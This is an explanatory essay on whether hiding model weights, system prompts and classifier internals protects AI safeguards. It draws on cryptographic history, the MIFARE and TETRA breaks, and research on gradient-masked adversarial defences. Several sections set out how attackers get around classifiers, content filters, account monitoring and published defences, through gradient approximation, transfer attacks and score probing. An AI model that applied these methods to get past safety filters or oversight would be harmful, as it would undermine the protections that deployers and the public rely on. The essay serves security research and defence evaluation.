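# When hiding model internals protects AI safety measures and when it only delays attackers

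## What can be hidden in an AI system, and when does secrecy count as protection?

Companies that offer AI language models over the internet publish some facts about them and keep others secret. The secrets usually include the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves), the instructions the company gives the model before a conversation starts, and the workings of the filters that block dangerous requests. Companies have commercial reasons for this secrecy. It may also improve safety, because someone who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack should find it harder to get around a safeguard without knowing how it works.

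Security engineers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether hiding a system's design protects it. They call this approach "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism. In their experience, a secret such as a password protects a system for as long as its owner keeps it, but a secret design tends to work only until someone makes the effort to figure it out. The question for AI is which of a company's secrets protect it the way a password does, and which only delay attackers.

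### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Deployments differ, and some skip steps, but a well-guarded one handles the question roughly as follows.

The question first goes to an input classifier, a separate model that scores how dangerous each request looks. The company hides the classifier's weights, the examples it learned from, the score, and the threshold above which it blocks a request. Users see no sign of the check unless it blocks their question, in which case they get a refusal or an error message and learn that this wording did not get through.

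Next, the company's software puts a system prompt in front of the question. This is a set of instructions, sometimes pages long, on tone, permitted topics and what to decline. Users do not normally see the text, though they see its effects.

The model then processes the two together, breaking the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. Software turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The company hides the weights and usually most or all of the logits, while the user sees the chosen tokens. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies may withhold that reasoning or show only a summary.

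An output classifier checks the model's answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. Its workings are as secret as the input classifier's, but the user can see when an answer stops partway. Account monitoring continues after the conversation ends. The company stores conversations and searches them, often across many accounts and weeks, for patterns that no single message shows. Users see no sign of this monitoring until they receive a warning or suspension, and they may never learn what prompted it.

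### What an attacker can reach

An attacker here is anyone looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. Attackers differ in how much of the system they can access.

| Access | What the attacker gets | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights ("white-box") | The whole model | Unlimited private trials, any calculation, retraining |
| Scores | A number with each answer | Seeing whether a failed attempt came closer than the last |
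| A yes-or-no answer | Passed or blocked | Trial and error, with little guidance |
| No queries | Nothing from the target | Preparing an attack elsewhere and hoping it works |

White-box access lets someone compute the gradient, which shows which small changes to an input would move the output furthest in a wanted direction. Some defences, known as gradient masking, try to disrupt that calculation without fixing the model's errors. Open-weight models give everyone white-box access because anyone can download their weights.

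Someone who can only send inputs and see outputs has black-box access. The difficulty of an attack then depends heavily on how detailed the outputs are. A thief facing a bicycle lock with four dials may have to try all 10,000 combinations if they learn only whether the lock opens, but needs at most 40 tries if they can feel each dial click into place. A model's scores help an attacker in the same way, by showing whether a change to the input brings the attack closer to success. An attacker who cannot query the target, or does not dare to, can develop the attack on a surrogate model that they control and then use it on the target. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

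Access also varies between parts of the same system. A user may see the model's full text output, only a yes or no from the classifier, and nothing from account monitoring. Knowing the design is separate from having this access, since a company can publish exactly how it trained a classifier without releasing its weights or scores.

### Designs and keys

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Armies had begun using the telegraph and needed ciphers that soldiers could use in the field without large secret codebooks, which an enemy could capture. His second rule was that a cipher system should not require secrecy, and that its capture should do no harm. His third was that correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like. The second rule is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, and it means that a system should stay secure even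 when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system".

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in a 1975 paper. Levchenko (2017) reproduces its key page in *CSE 127*, a set of lecture slides. They called the principle "open design" and gave three reasons for it. Reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it. Sceptical users can check that the system is good enough before relying on it, an argument now also made for AI transparency. And nobody can realistically keep a design secret once the system is widely distributed. The third reason is weaker for a chatbot that runs only on its owner's servers than it was for software on tape, but the first two are just as strong.

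In an often forgotten footnote to the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that military security specialists generally accepted that a mechanism should not depend on an attacker's ignorance, but that some would still keep the design secret. Their reason was that secrecy might make breaking in significantly harder, and especially increase the risk of detection. The disagreement was over whether secrecy adds anything to a system that is already sound.

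A key is also a secret, but it is much safer to depend on than a secret design. It is hard to guess. A 128-bit key, a common length today, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine trying a trillion of them every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. A key is also easy to change. If it leaks, its owner can generate another, whereas the owner of a leaked design has to invent, test and distribute a new system. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, adds that a stolen key opens only one user's messages.

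An AI company has ordinary keys, such as the credentials that guard its servers and identify its customers, but no part peculiar to machine learning works well as a key. Nobody could guess the weights, but replacing them means training again, and all users share the same set. An attacker also doesn't need the weights to query a public model, whereas a ciphertext is useless without its key. A system prompt is easy to change, but an attacker only has to find a request that succeeds despite it, not recover its exact wording. A classifier's threshold is a single number, and anyone can find out which side of it a request falls on by sending the request.

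Choosing a different component to hide would not fully solve the problem. A cipher gives access to whoever holds the key, but users of a public chatbot hold no such secret, so its safeguard has to tell a toxicologist from a poisoner by what they write. A company can reintroduce a real key by checking who its customers are and giving some of them credentials with wider permissions.

### Fixed cost and per-use cost

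The parts of an AI system don't map neatly onto a cryptographic key, so it helps to have a test that doesn't depend on identifying one. Let F be the effort needed to find an attack, and c the effort needed for each later use. Then N uses take F + N·c in total, or an average of F/N + c per use. As N grows, F/N approaches zero, so the average approaches c. A secret that raises only F therefore delays attackers, while a safeguard that keeps c high continues to protect the system after an attack is found.

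The figures below are an illustration, with invented prices. Take a "use" to be one dangerous question answered.

| Safeguard | F | c | Cost per use, one attacker, 10 uses | Cost per use, shared attack, 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known design | $1,000 | $1 | $101 | $1.01 |
| The same design, kept secret | $20,000 | $1 | $2,001 | $1.20 |
| Known design, costly to get past each time | $1,000 | $50 | $150 | $50.01 |

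Secrecy looks like by far the best protection against a lone attacker. Once someone posts the attack and others copy it, the secret adds 19 cents to the cost of each use. The costly safeguard starts to protect better than the secret one at about 388 uses.

Someone planning one terrible act might need only a few dozen answers. When N is that small, F is nearly the whole cost, unless someone else has already paid it and published the result. Sharing is therefore the main danger to this kind of secret. Frequent repair can also turn F from a one-time cost into a per-use cost. If the company notices the attack and repairs the system after every 100 uses, and each new search costs as much as the last, the attacker pays $20,000 for a search every 100 uses. The total is then $201 per use, however large N becomes. This works only when the company can detect the attack and the repair holds.

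Delay has some value. Kerckhoffs thought battlefield messages mattered for a few hours, and a cipher that takes a week to break is good enough for those. But it is a mistake to treat a delay of unknown length as permanent protection.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security in the Clinton White House, tried to explain in a 2001 draft why soldiers and programmers hold opposite views of secrecy. His central example is a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but the second walks past if he has heard about it. How well the pit works therefore depends on whether an attack is the first or one of many, how much attackers learn from each attempt, and whether they tell each other.

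Computer systems usually do badly on all of these. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which permanently freeze the software. An attacker with only one copy has a one-in-twelve chance of getting in, but an attacker with many copies can try each way in turn. People all over the world can also do this at the same time and share what they learn.

The defender can respond by moving the pits. If their positions change at random every morning, attackers can't use what they learned the day before, and each attack is again a first attack. Swire explains the strength of cryptographic keys in the same way. He also distinguishes pits from hidden cameras. Attackers learn where a pit is when someone falls in, but they can walk past a camera many times and learn nothing about it, provided that the owner does not publish the pictures. Secrecy about surveillance therefore remains useful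 under repeated attack.

In the 2004 article that grew out of the draft, Swire asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the four combinations. In the "open source" case, disclosure helps defenders a good deal and attackers little, so publishing is right. The "military" case is the reverse. In the "information sharing" case, disclosure helps both sides considerably, and in the "public domain" case it helps neither much. The choice between secrecy and disclosure depends largely on whether defenders can act on what they learn. An army can send a correction down the chain of command to people it recognises, but when the defenders are millions of strangers running the same software, there is no private channel, and a public announcement may be the only way to get the repair made.

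Practitioners criticised Swire's model as soon as he posted it to a security mailing list. Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, described the work as an inquiry into how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies beyond ciphers. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected that the word "attack" covered two different activities. The first is searching for flaws, usually in a copy of the program that the researcher runs, fully controls and can return to any earlier state. The second, breaking into someone else's machine, comes later. Aitel mentioned web applications as one of the few cases where researchers search for flaws on a system they do not host.

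That objection makes the model more useful for AI. An open-weight model is like the program at home, since its maker sees none of the failed attempts, while a hosted chatbot is like the web application, since every probe passes through the company's logs. Conditions are otherwise bad for secrecy, because attempts take little effort, attackers learn a little from each refusal, and people can quickly copy and share a wording that works.

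It is hard to know how much information each refusal gives attackers. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, identified this quantity, which Swire labels L, as the weak point of Swire's model. A defender who underestimates L will conclude that attackers need weeks when they need less time. In reply, Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate. An AI company has to make this estimate when deciding whether to hide a classifier's score.

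### Why open and closed systems can come out equal

Swire's two effects might also cancel exactly. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, proves in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that they do under ideal conditions. He first presented the result in 2002, using mathematics from the study of software reliability.

Testers find the most obvious bugs first, so the bugs that remain become rarer as testing continues. After ten minutes they may find a bug that turns up on average once in ten minutes, and after a million hours they should have found nearly all those that turn up more often than once in a million hours. In Anderson's model, a large system fails at a rate of about K/t after t hours of testing and repair, where K depends on the quality of the original code.

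Closing the system makes each bug take λ times as long to find, both for attackers and for the defenders' testers, who also work without the source code. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software.) The testers' t hours are then worth only t/λ, so the system they release still contains more of the easy bugs. The attackers' success rate is therefore K/(λ · t/λ), which is K/t, the same as for the open system. If secrecy slowed only the attackers, their rate would be K/(λt) and the system would be λ times safer.

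The result requires many independent bugs that people find at random and the defender fixes as soon as someone finds them. Anderson never claimed that real systems meet these conditions. The theorem is useful because it replaces a vague argument with a list of ways one side might gain an advantage, several of which are relevant to AI.

A company can test its own model with access to the weights, while outsiders can only query it. λ then slows only the attackers, so its effect no longer seems to cancel out. Anderson considers the equivalent for commercial software, where dozens of insiders test with the source code before tens of thousands of outsiders test without it. He argues that even if λ were as high as 100, the outsiders' effort would soon outweigh the insiders' head start. But those outsiders were beta testers, who report what they find, and jailbreakers may not.

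Slow repair is another weakness. Anderson notes that IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported it. He also shows how large numbers of rare flaws favour attackers. If a system has a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours, an attacker needs about a thousand hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours has very little chance of having found that same bug first.

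Correlated flaws may matter most for AI. The cryptographic processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs had been around for some twenty years, and related mistakes had built up in them because few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged the technology largely ineffective as a result. A universal jailbreak is a sign that a model has correlated flaws too, because a single discovery works across a whole class of requests.

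### Two secret designs and how long they lasted

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card chip that was adopted by office buildings and transport systems around the world, including for London's Oyster card. The manufacturer kept the cipher secret, and it stayed secret for 14 years, across more than a billion units, according to Nohl, Evans and colleagues in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*. In 2008 they recovered the cipher from the chip itself, which had no tamper-proofing to stop them. They photographed its layers through an ordinary optical microscope and used software to recognise the repeated circuit patterns.

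The cipher they found was weak. Its keys had 48 bits, so an array of 64 programmable chips could try them all in under 50 minutes. Faults in the random numbers and the login procedure allowed faster attacks, and Nohl's conference slides (2008) list one that took about 30 seconds on a PC. In the terms used above, the secret had raised F, and c was half a minute of computing. A second team, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, recovered the same cipher by studying how cards and readers behaved. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, 2008) dates that recovery to March 2008, three months after Nohl and a colleague gave a first public talk.

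Nohl's slides conclude that obscurity helps only in the short run, and that the lack of outside review hurts later. The secrecy lasted fourteen years, which is fairly long for a bus ticket system. But nobody had chosen when it would end, and it ended for every card at once, while the Netherlands was preparing to build a national ticketing system on the chip.

Police forces, armies and infrastructure operators in more than 100 countries use the TETRA radio standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued it in 1995 and showed its encryption algorithms only to parties that signed a non-disclosure agreement. Three researchers at the Dutch consultancy Midnight Blue began studying it in January 2021. Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* reports that they extracted the algorithms from a Motorola radio bought online. By December 2021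 they were in touch with the Dutch authorities, and in July 2023, 28 years after the standard appeared, they announced five vulnerabilities.

Midnight Blue found that TEA1, one of TETRA's four encryption algorithms, contained a step whose only purpose was to weaken the key. The step reduced the key's effective length from 80 bits to about 32, so consumer hardware could break it in minutes. Midnight Blue also broke it on a laptop from 1998. The researchers had no hard evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, but they pointed out that this kind of eavesdropping leaves no trace, so the lack of evidence proves little. In October 2023 ETSI decided to publish the algorithms. In Land Mobile's *ETSI reveals TETRA algorithms*, its spokesperson said that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s.

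Both secrets lasted a long time, a point in favour of secrecy that its critics tend to leave out. But the TETRA secret seems to have lasted because few people looked, since a small team with one radio needed less than a year to uncover it. During those decades, TEA1's users were the people who most needed a warning about it. The two cases are also not a fair sample, because secret designs that still hold, or that a spy agency broke quietly, don't appear in the literature.

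These cases also do not carry over to AI unchanged. The attackers had the chip and the radio in hand, as the user of an open-weight model has the weights. Attackers of a hosted model can only observe its behaviour, so the Radboud team's method is the closer comparison.

### Secrecy and control

A company that keeps its model's weights private gains control as well as secrecy. Because it runs every copy of the model, it can log requests, limit how many an account sends, suspend accounts, fix a safeguard quickly and withdraw the model altogether. It would keep these powers even if it disclosed much else about the system, such as its system prompt and a full description of its classifiers.

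The maker of MIFARE Classic kept its cipher secret, but it could not detect someone polishing down a chip to study its circuits, and once the cipher was public it could not change it in the billion cards already in people's wallets. TETRA manufacturers had somewhat more control because they could patch some of the flaws in software. They could not patch TEA1, so Midnight Blue advised its users to add another layer of encryption or treat their traffic as unprotected.

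The cost test separates the effect of hiding a model's design from the effect of controlling access to the model. Hiding the design raises F, the fixed cost of developing an attack. Access controls work differently. Logging and suspensions raise c, the cost of each use, because each use puts an account at risk. Rate limits hold down N, the number of uses, and fixing flaws quickly makes the attacker incur F again. People who credit closed models with safety often do not distinguish secrecy from access control, and when attackers fail against a hosted model in an experiment, either may be the reason.

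Control depends on one secret, the model's weights. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's logging, limits or ability to shut it down. The weights therefore need the same protection as a key. But a company can replace a stolen key, while replacing the weights would not stop the stolen copy from working.

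## Why did defences that hid their gradients fail?

Several teams that tried to protect image classifiers relied on obscurity by accident. Their defences left the classifier's errors in place and only made them harder to find, much as the maker of MIFARE Classic had deliberately hidden a weak cipher. Between 2016 and 2020, other researchers broke about thirty published defences, often because they had this flaw. Both sides usually published their code and figures, so these cases show in unusual detail what happens when a defence relies on obscurity.

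### How an attacker uses the gradient

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The network turns these numbers into a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. An adversarial example is a picture that has been altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the classifier gets wrong.

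During training, software adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability. An attacker with the weights can instead keep them fixed and change the picture to increase the loss. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows whether slightly raising each of its 3,072 numbers would increase or decrease the loss. They then move every number a small step in the direction that increases the loss, trim any change that goes over a set limit, and repeat, often a hundred times or more. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031.

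Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that changing any one number in the picture by one unit shifts the gap between the scores for "cat" and "dog" by 0.05. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 0.031 in the directions the gradient gives shifts the gap by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.031, or about 4.8. If the attacker doesn't know the gradient and moves each number up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is about 0.09, roughly 55 times smaller.

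A defence that spoils the gradient therefore does very well in a simple test. The tester runs a gradient attack, the attack fails, and the classifier's accuracy stays high. Accuracy would also stay high if the classifier had no errors close to the test pictures, so the tester can't tell from accuracy alone whether there are no such errors or the attack just failed to find them.

### Defensive distillation

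Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that seemed to solve most of the problem. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to get a smaller model. The team kept the size the same and used distillation to smooth the network, reasoning that an attacker would have little gradient to follow if small changes to a picture barely changed the outputs.

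Their method changes the temperature, T, in the softmax function, which gives class i the probability e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T), where z_i is the score of class i and T is normally 1. They trained one network at a high temperature and used its probabilities as labels for the training pictures. They then trained a second network of the same shape on those labels, again at the high temperature, and set T back to 1 when they put it into use. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) explained in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that they reset T to make the network's predictions more confident.

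Attack success fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Higher temperatures worked better, and the gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10^30.

Much of this came from the way computers store small numbers. Suppose an ordinary network scores the right class 5 points above a wrong one. The wrong class then gets e^−5, or 0.7%, of the right class's probability. During training at T = 100, softmax divides every score by 100, so the network has to learn a gap of 500 to produce the same ratio. When T goes back to 1, the division stops and the ratio becomes e^−500, or about 7 × 10^−218. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent anything much smaller than 10^−45, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The gradient is proportional to that probability, so it becomes zero too.

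Dividing all the scores by the same number never changes which one is largest, so setting T back to 1 did not change any of the trained network's decisions, including the wrong ones.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed the effect by measurement in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of the scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. An attacker with the weights can restore the division by T. With that and two other small changes to an existing attack, Carlini and Wagner made the distilled network give their chosen wrong answer for 96.4% of digits, altering fewer than 5% of the pixels on average. The same attack, though tuned for distilled networks, succeeded 86% of the time against a network with no defence.

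A month later the same two researchers published stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) and reached a 100% success rate on both data sets. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. An older attack did worse as the temperature rose, just as the defence's inventors had found. With the new attack, the size of the change needed to fool a network was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

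They then attacked without using the distilled network's gradient. They built adversarial examples that an ordinary network got badly wrong, then tested them on the distilled network, which also got them wrong. At the strongest setting, this transfer attack succeeded every time. However, one fast, single-step attack kept failing even after they restored the division, and they could not explain why.

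### A one-number example

Rounding can also hide a gradient. Suppose a classifier's only input is a picture's brightness, x, and every picture with x between 0.5 and 0.8 shows a cat. Without rounding, the classifier computes 10 × (x − 0.62) and answers "cat" if the result is positive, so it is wrong about cats darker than 0.62. It gets a picture at 0.66 right, with a score of 0.4. The slope is 10 everywhere, so an attacker can see that darkening the picture will lower the score. At 0.60 the score is −0.2, and the classifier no longer answers "cat".

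Now suppose the owner adds a defence that rounds x to one decimal place before the classifier sees it.

| Brightness | Score without rounding | Rounded to | Score with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.66 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.60 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The score is now flat between 0.65 and 0.75, so the slope at 0.66 is zero. It is also zero everywhere else except at the jumps, where it is undefined. A gradient attack therefore takes steps of size zero and fails. But the classifier is now worse, because it also gets the picture at 0.64 wrong. The nearest error to 0.66 is now just over 0.01 away, down from 0.04.

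An attacker can find that error by ignoring the rounding and using the old slope of 10. They can also estimate the slope by comparing the scores at 0.60 and 0.72. The scores differ by 1.0 over a distance of 0.12, which gives a slope of about 8. This method requires the classifier's scores but not its gradient.

### Seven defences out of nine

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, investigated how common gradient masking was among defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They studied nine defences whose inventors claimed they would withstand an attacker with the weights. They left out two that came with mathematical guarantees and one whose inventors claimed it would stop only attackers without the weights. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows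 from how a defence is built. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

| Defence | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the picture | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance from their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
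| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and border at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Repairs the picture with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Swaps the picture for a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked pictures | None | 47% |
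| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks against an earlier model | None | 15% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the teams used different data sets and limits. Defense-GAN's 55%, for instance, was measured on handwritten digits, which are much easier than photographs. The figures for thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend were measured without the adversarial training that their inventors suggested adding.

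A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran the picture through the real defence to get its output, but replaced that operation with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run, so a gradient computed for one set of choices is wrong for the next. Attackers can average the gradient over several runs instead, and ten runs were enough against stochastic activation pruning.

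Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence processes the picture many times, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10^−30 and a hundred factors of 1.5 to about 4 × 10^17, and an attacker can use neither. Athalye and colleagues proposed searching over different variables, chosen so that the processing leaves the pictures they describe unchanged. They broke PixelDefend more simply, by approximating its gradient as they had for defences with shattered gradients.

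A masked gradient can also mislead the defender, as happened with thermometer encoding. With ten levels, this encoding turns every colour value between 0.6 and 0.7 into six ones followed by four zeros. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The adversarial training had used a weak attack, so the network had not learned to resist a strong one.

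Athalye and colleagues gave a defence no credit for slowing an attack, for example from one second to ten. By the cost test, such a defence raises c, the cost of each use, but c stays tiny. Gradient masking mainly raises F, the effort of working out an attack, and Athalye and colleagues published their attack code for anyone to reuse.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients.

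- An attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small steps. The small steps should do at least as well, so they have probably got stuck.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one with them. Someone with white-box access can run any black-box attack as well, so this should never happen if both attack properly.
- The attack still fails on some pictures when there is no limit on the changes. With no limit the attacker could replace the whole picture, so every attack should succeed.
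- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit on changes does not raise the success rate.

The original paper on thermometer encoding reported a sign that the defence hid its gradients, which was that an attack made without the model's weights worked better than one that used them. The attack that used the weights left accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples prepared on a different network lowered it to 67%.

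Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not catch every case, but many researchers treated it as a test and claimed that a defence with none of the five signs was robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. On pictures from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network without the noise kept 65.44% accuracy under a standard attack, and one with the noise kept 70.26%. When the attacker averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 62.70%, slightly worse than the network without noise.

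### Obscurity as a measurable gap

A team at DeepMind reached similar conclusions at about the same time and defined the problem formally. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the true risk L as the average loss when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. A tester can only measure the risk under a particular attack f, written L̂(f). The model's obscurity to that attack is L − L̂(f), the loss that the attack fails to find. Nobody can compute L exactly, but if a stronger attack finds more loss, the gap is at least as large as the difference.

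The high-level guided denoiser, a defence that cleans up a picture before classification, won a competition in which more than 100 attacks tried to fool defences that the attackers could not see. Its inventors had also tested it with adversarial examples made for the undefended network. When Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind repeated that test, the defence kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet. But the denoiser is itself a neural network with a usable gradient, and when the team attacked the denoiser and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

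They attacked other defences without gradients, by nudging the picture in random directions and comparing the scores, much like comparing 0.60 with 0.72 in the rounding example. PixelDefend fell from 75% to about 10%, and a defence that compresses pictures as JPEG files fell from 15% to zero.

Uesato and colleagues also argued that obscurity harms the defender, because someone who can't attack a model efficiently can't test it efficiently either, and may deploy it without knowing how badly it can fail. In Anderson's model, closing software's source code likewise hinders testers as well as attackers. Hiding gradients also hinders adversarial training, which needs a new attack on the training images at every step, because attacks that don't use gradients are far too slow for that.

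### Why better testing was not enough

The obvious remedy was to test every defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that particular defence. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test, and got past every one.

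One of the thirteen defences deliberately masked its gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer of the network and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture could then change which values were kept and make the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed the jumps by averaging over 20,000 small random changes, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The network had also been adversarially trained, which would have given it real protection on its own, so the masking made it less secure.

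The original tests had failed for ordinary reasons. Many teams had reused an attack designed for someone else's defence. One had left a standard step out of its attack code. Another seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues expected its defence to hold. That defence used a separate detector for each class of picture, and the team's own attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes when fooling one would have been enough. Correcting the attack cut the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

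Breaking earlier defences had often required new techniques, but techniques that earlier attackers had published were enough to break all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues still had to adapt their attacks to each defence by hand, because no single attack worked on everything. They also pointed out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so surviving a list of old attacks is little evidence that a defence works.

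Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 recent defences. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### What held up

Adversarial training held up in these studies. During training, software alters each picture to fool the current network, and the network then learns to classify the altered version correctly. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of max_δ ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), where δ is any change within the limit and ℓ is the loss on picture x with the correct label y. This removes some of the errors instead of hiding them. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the standard version's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 below the 47% its inventors had reported. Uesato and colleagues also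 tried their gradient-free attack, and found only 0.2% of pictures on which it succeeded and the gradient attack had failed.

Progress since then has been real but slow. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a 2019 model that classifies 59.53% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack at the usual limit of 8/255. The models that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard include several at 63% to 66%, one of which gets 91.10% of unaltered pictures right and 65.87% of attacked ones. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists a 2023 model at 71.1%. There have been many attempts, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench from 2018 to 2024 alone.

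Even at 71% accuracy, the model is wrong on nearly three in ten pictures after changes that people would hardly notice. True accuracy may be even lower, because RobustBench relies on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely.

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak tests by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, a common method, the classifier labels many copies of a picture with random noise added, and the label with the most votes wins. A small change to the picture can shift the vote only by a limited amount. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no change shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

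With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the votes, that length is about 0.58. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, this lets each number change by about 0.01, a third of the limit in the usual tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that such guarantees typically cover changes smaller than the ones people fail to notice, and that they take a lot of computing. It says adversarial training is still robust in tests, but is hard to scale to large models, reduces accuracy, and does not work against kinds of change left out of the training.

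Neither approach depends on hiding anything from the attacker. A certificate holds even against someone who has the weights, the code and the proof, which is the standard Kerckhoffs set for ciphers. But it covers only very small changes to an image, and nobody has a comparable definition of a "small change" for a request typed to a chatbot.

### Attackers who lack the weights

Carlini and Wagner, Athalye and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues all assumed that the attacker had the weights. This was fair, because the defences they chose were meant to withstand such an attacker. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes tests with perfect knowledge as a worst case, which puts an upper limit on the damage. A company that keeps its weights private usually relies on a weaker claim, that its safeguards will stop people who don't have the weights.

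Some evidence suggests that hiding the weights helps. The guided denoiser beat more than 100 attacks from people who could not see it, but scored zero against attackers who could. Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, because they need a stand-in model very similar to the target. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examined nine defences against attackers without the weights, because a defence that fails in the worst case might still be useful against a weaker attacker.

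Other attacks, however, did not need the defended model's gradients. Carlini and Wagner's transferred examples fooled the distilled network every time at the strongest setting. The gradient-free attack on PixelDefend and JPEG compression used only the model's output scores, so in principle an outsider could have run it against a service that returned them. But Uesato and colleagues ran it on their own copies of the models, with no limit on attempts and no company monitoring them.

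## How much can attackers learn from a model's answers alone?

Attackers with only black-box access cannot compute a model's gradient, but they can get much of the same information by attacking a surrogate trained on the target's answers, estimating the gradient from any scores the service returns, or searching for the point where a yes-or-no answer changes. Most measurements of these attacks come from image classifiers and spam filters, because researchers could query them millions of times and check exactly how small a change to the input was enough to alter the output.

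### Attacking a stand-in

Two classifiers that learn to tell cats from dogs using similar pictures tend to make similar mistakes, even when their designs differ. Each learns whatever patterns work best, and these are often the same for both, so a change that disturbs those patterns affects both classifiers.
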